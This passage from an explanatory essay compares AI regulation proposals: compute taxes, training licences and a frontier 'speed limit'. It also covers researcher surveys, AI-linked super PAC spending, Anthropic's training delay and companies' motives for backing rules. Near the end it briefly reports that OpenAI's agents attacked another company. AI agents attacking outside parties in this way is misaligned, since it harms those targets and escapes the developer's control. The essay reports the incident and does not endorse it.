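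Amodei's June proposal would let the government reverse a model's release. A company can switch off a closed model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model, which anyone can download and modify. A regulator that accounted for this would have to be stricter with open models before release than with closed ones. Meta, which was giving its models away at the time, had argued that SB 1047 would discourage open releases. A compute tax would treat open and closed training alike, although a developer that earns nothing from its model would find the tax harder to pay.

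### What AI researchers say in surveys

No known survey has asked AI researchers to choose between a compute tax and a training licence. The nearest evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those invited. Roughly a third thought slower progress would be better for humanity, and slightly more preferred faster progress. A large majority wanted safety research to have higher priority.

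Researchers were split much more evenly than the public, most of whom want AI to slow down, according to polls of Americans. Researchers may expect greater benefits, or they may dislike restrictions on their own work. But Grace and colleagues carried out their survey in 2023, before the incidents that changed Amodei's mind.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) reports a 2019 survey answered by 524 machine-learning researchers, a response rate of about 17 per cent. Respondents had high trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook and national militaries. A strong majority also thought institutions should review research for possible harms before publication, which is a kind of prior approval by fellow researchers rather than the state.

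With response rates this low, both surveys could be quite inaccurate if people who worry about AI were more likely to reply. The surveys also cover academics who will never train a frontier model, so they are a poor guide to opinion inside the six companies.

### Money and conduct

According to Common Dreams (2026), super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, had spent more than $55 million on 2026 races through groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money supported candidates of both parties.

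AI companies, executives and investors have funded political groups on opposing sides of AI regulation. Leading the Future, which launched in 2025 with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigns against what it considers excessive state regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Brockman's donations were personal, so they do not prove that OpenAI opposes the rules it publicly requests. But a legislator considering such rules might have given more weight to Leading the Future's advertising than to OpenAI's statements.

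The spending may also hurt its donors. In the Data for Progress poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from super PACs backed by AI companies or executives.

Companies' statements can also be compared with whether they voluntarily slow down. Anthropic has delayed the main stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and the model's behaviour. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, although the head of its laboratory had supported slower progress.

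Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to require. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have had access similar to employees' since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. If the most willing company does this, reports alone may not reveal much about a less willing one.

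### Concern, advantage or fear of something worse

A company might support rules because it is worried about AI, because the rules would hurt its competitors, or because it expects stricter ones if it refuses. It may have more than one of these motives, but we would expect different behaviour from each.

A worried company should accept burdens that it could avoid. Anthropic's delay is consistent with this, and so are its positions on state law and liability. According to the passages thezvi quotes, Amodei wants a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted cheap, predictable rules would ask for the opposite on both. However, it is hard to judge how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 per cent in early trading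 after the announcement, so investors did not treat the plan as a serious loss.

Critics point to Anthropic's own interests. Hot Air argues that the outside auditors would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to the company. A company in the lead may benefit if everyone slows down, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

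Anthropic's proposals give little support to the claim that it wants to burden small competitors. They would exempt small firms, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly stressed the need to spare companies that are not at the frontier. It is more plausible that Anthropic wants an advantage over large competitors, though the speed limit is an odd way to get one. If Congress copied Anthropic's own rule, only a model that advanced the frontier would trigger the wait, so the leader would wait most often and a company catching up could use its new models at once. Export controls fit the critics' explanation better because they hold back Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm.

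Fear of stricter measures explains some of the industry's behaviour on taxes. Roll Call reports that in January 2026 Amodei told billionaires that if they did not support a good version of a tax on extreme wealth, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". Altman's voluntary stake came after Sanders had proposed to take half. In other cases the timing counts against this explanation, since Amodei suggested a token tax more than a year before Casar's bill, and OpenAI proposed public ownership two months before Sanders introduced his bill.

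Altman's record on licensing fits the third motive better than the first. He called for licensing in 2023, when Congress seemed ready to regulate, and warned against prior approval in 2025, when it did not. Models had become more capable in between, so growing concern about risk should have made him more supportive of licensing. He may have had other reasons for the change, such as competition from China or doubts about whether officials could judge a model. OpenAI asked for national rules in September 2026, after its own agents had attacked another company and while senators were drafting a ban, and either event could explain the request.
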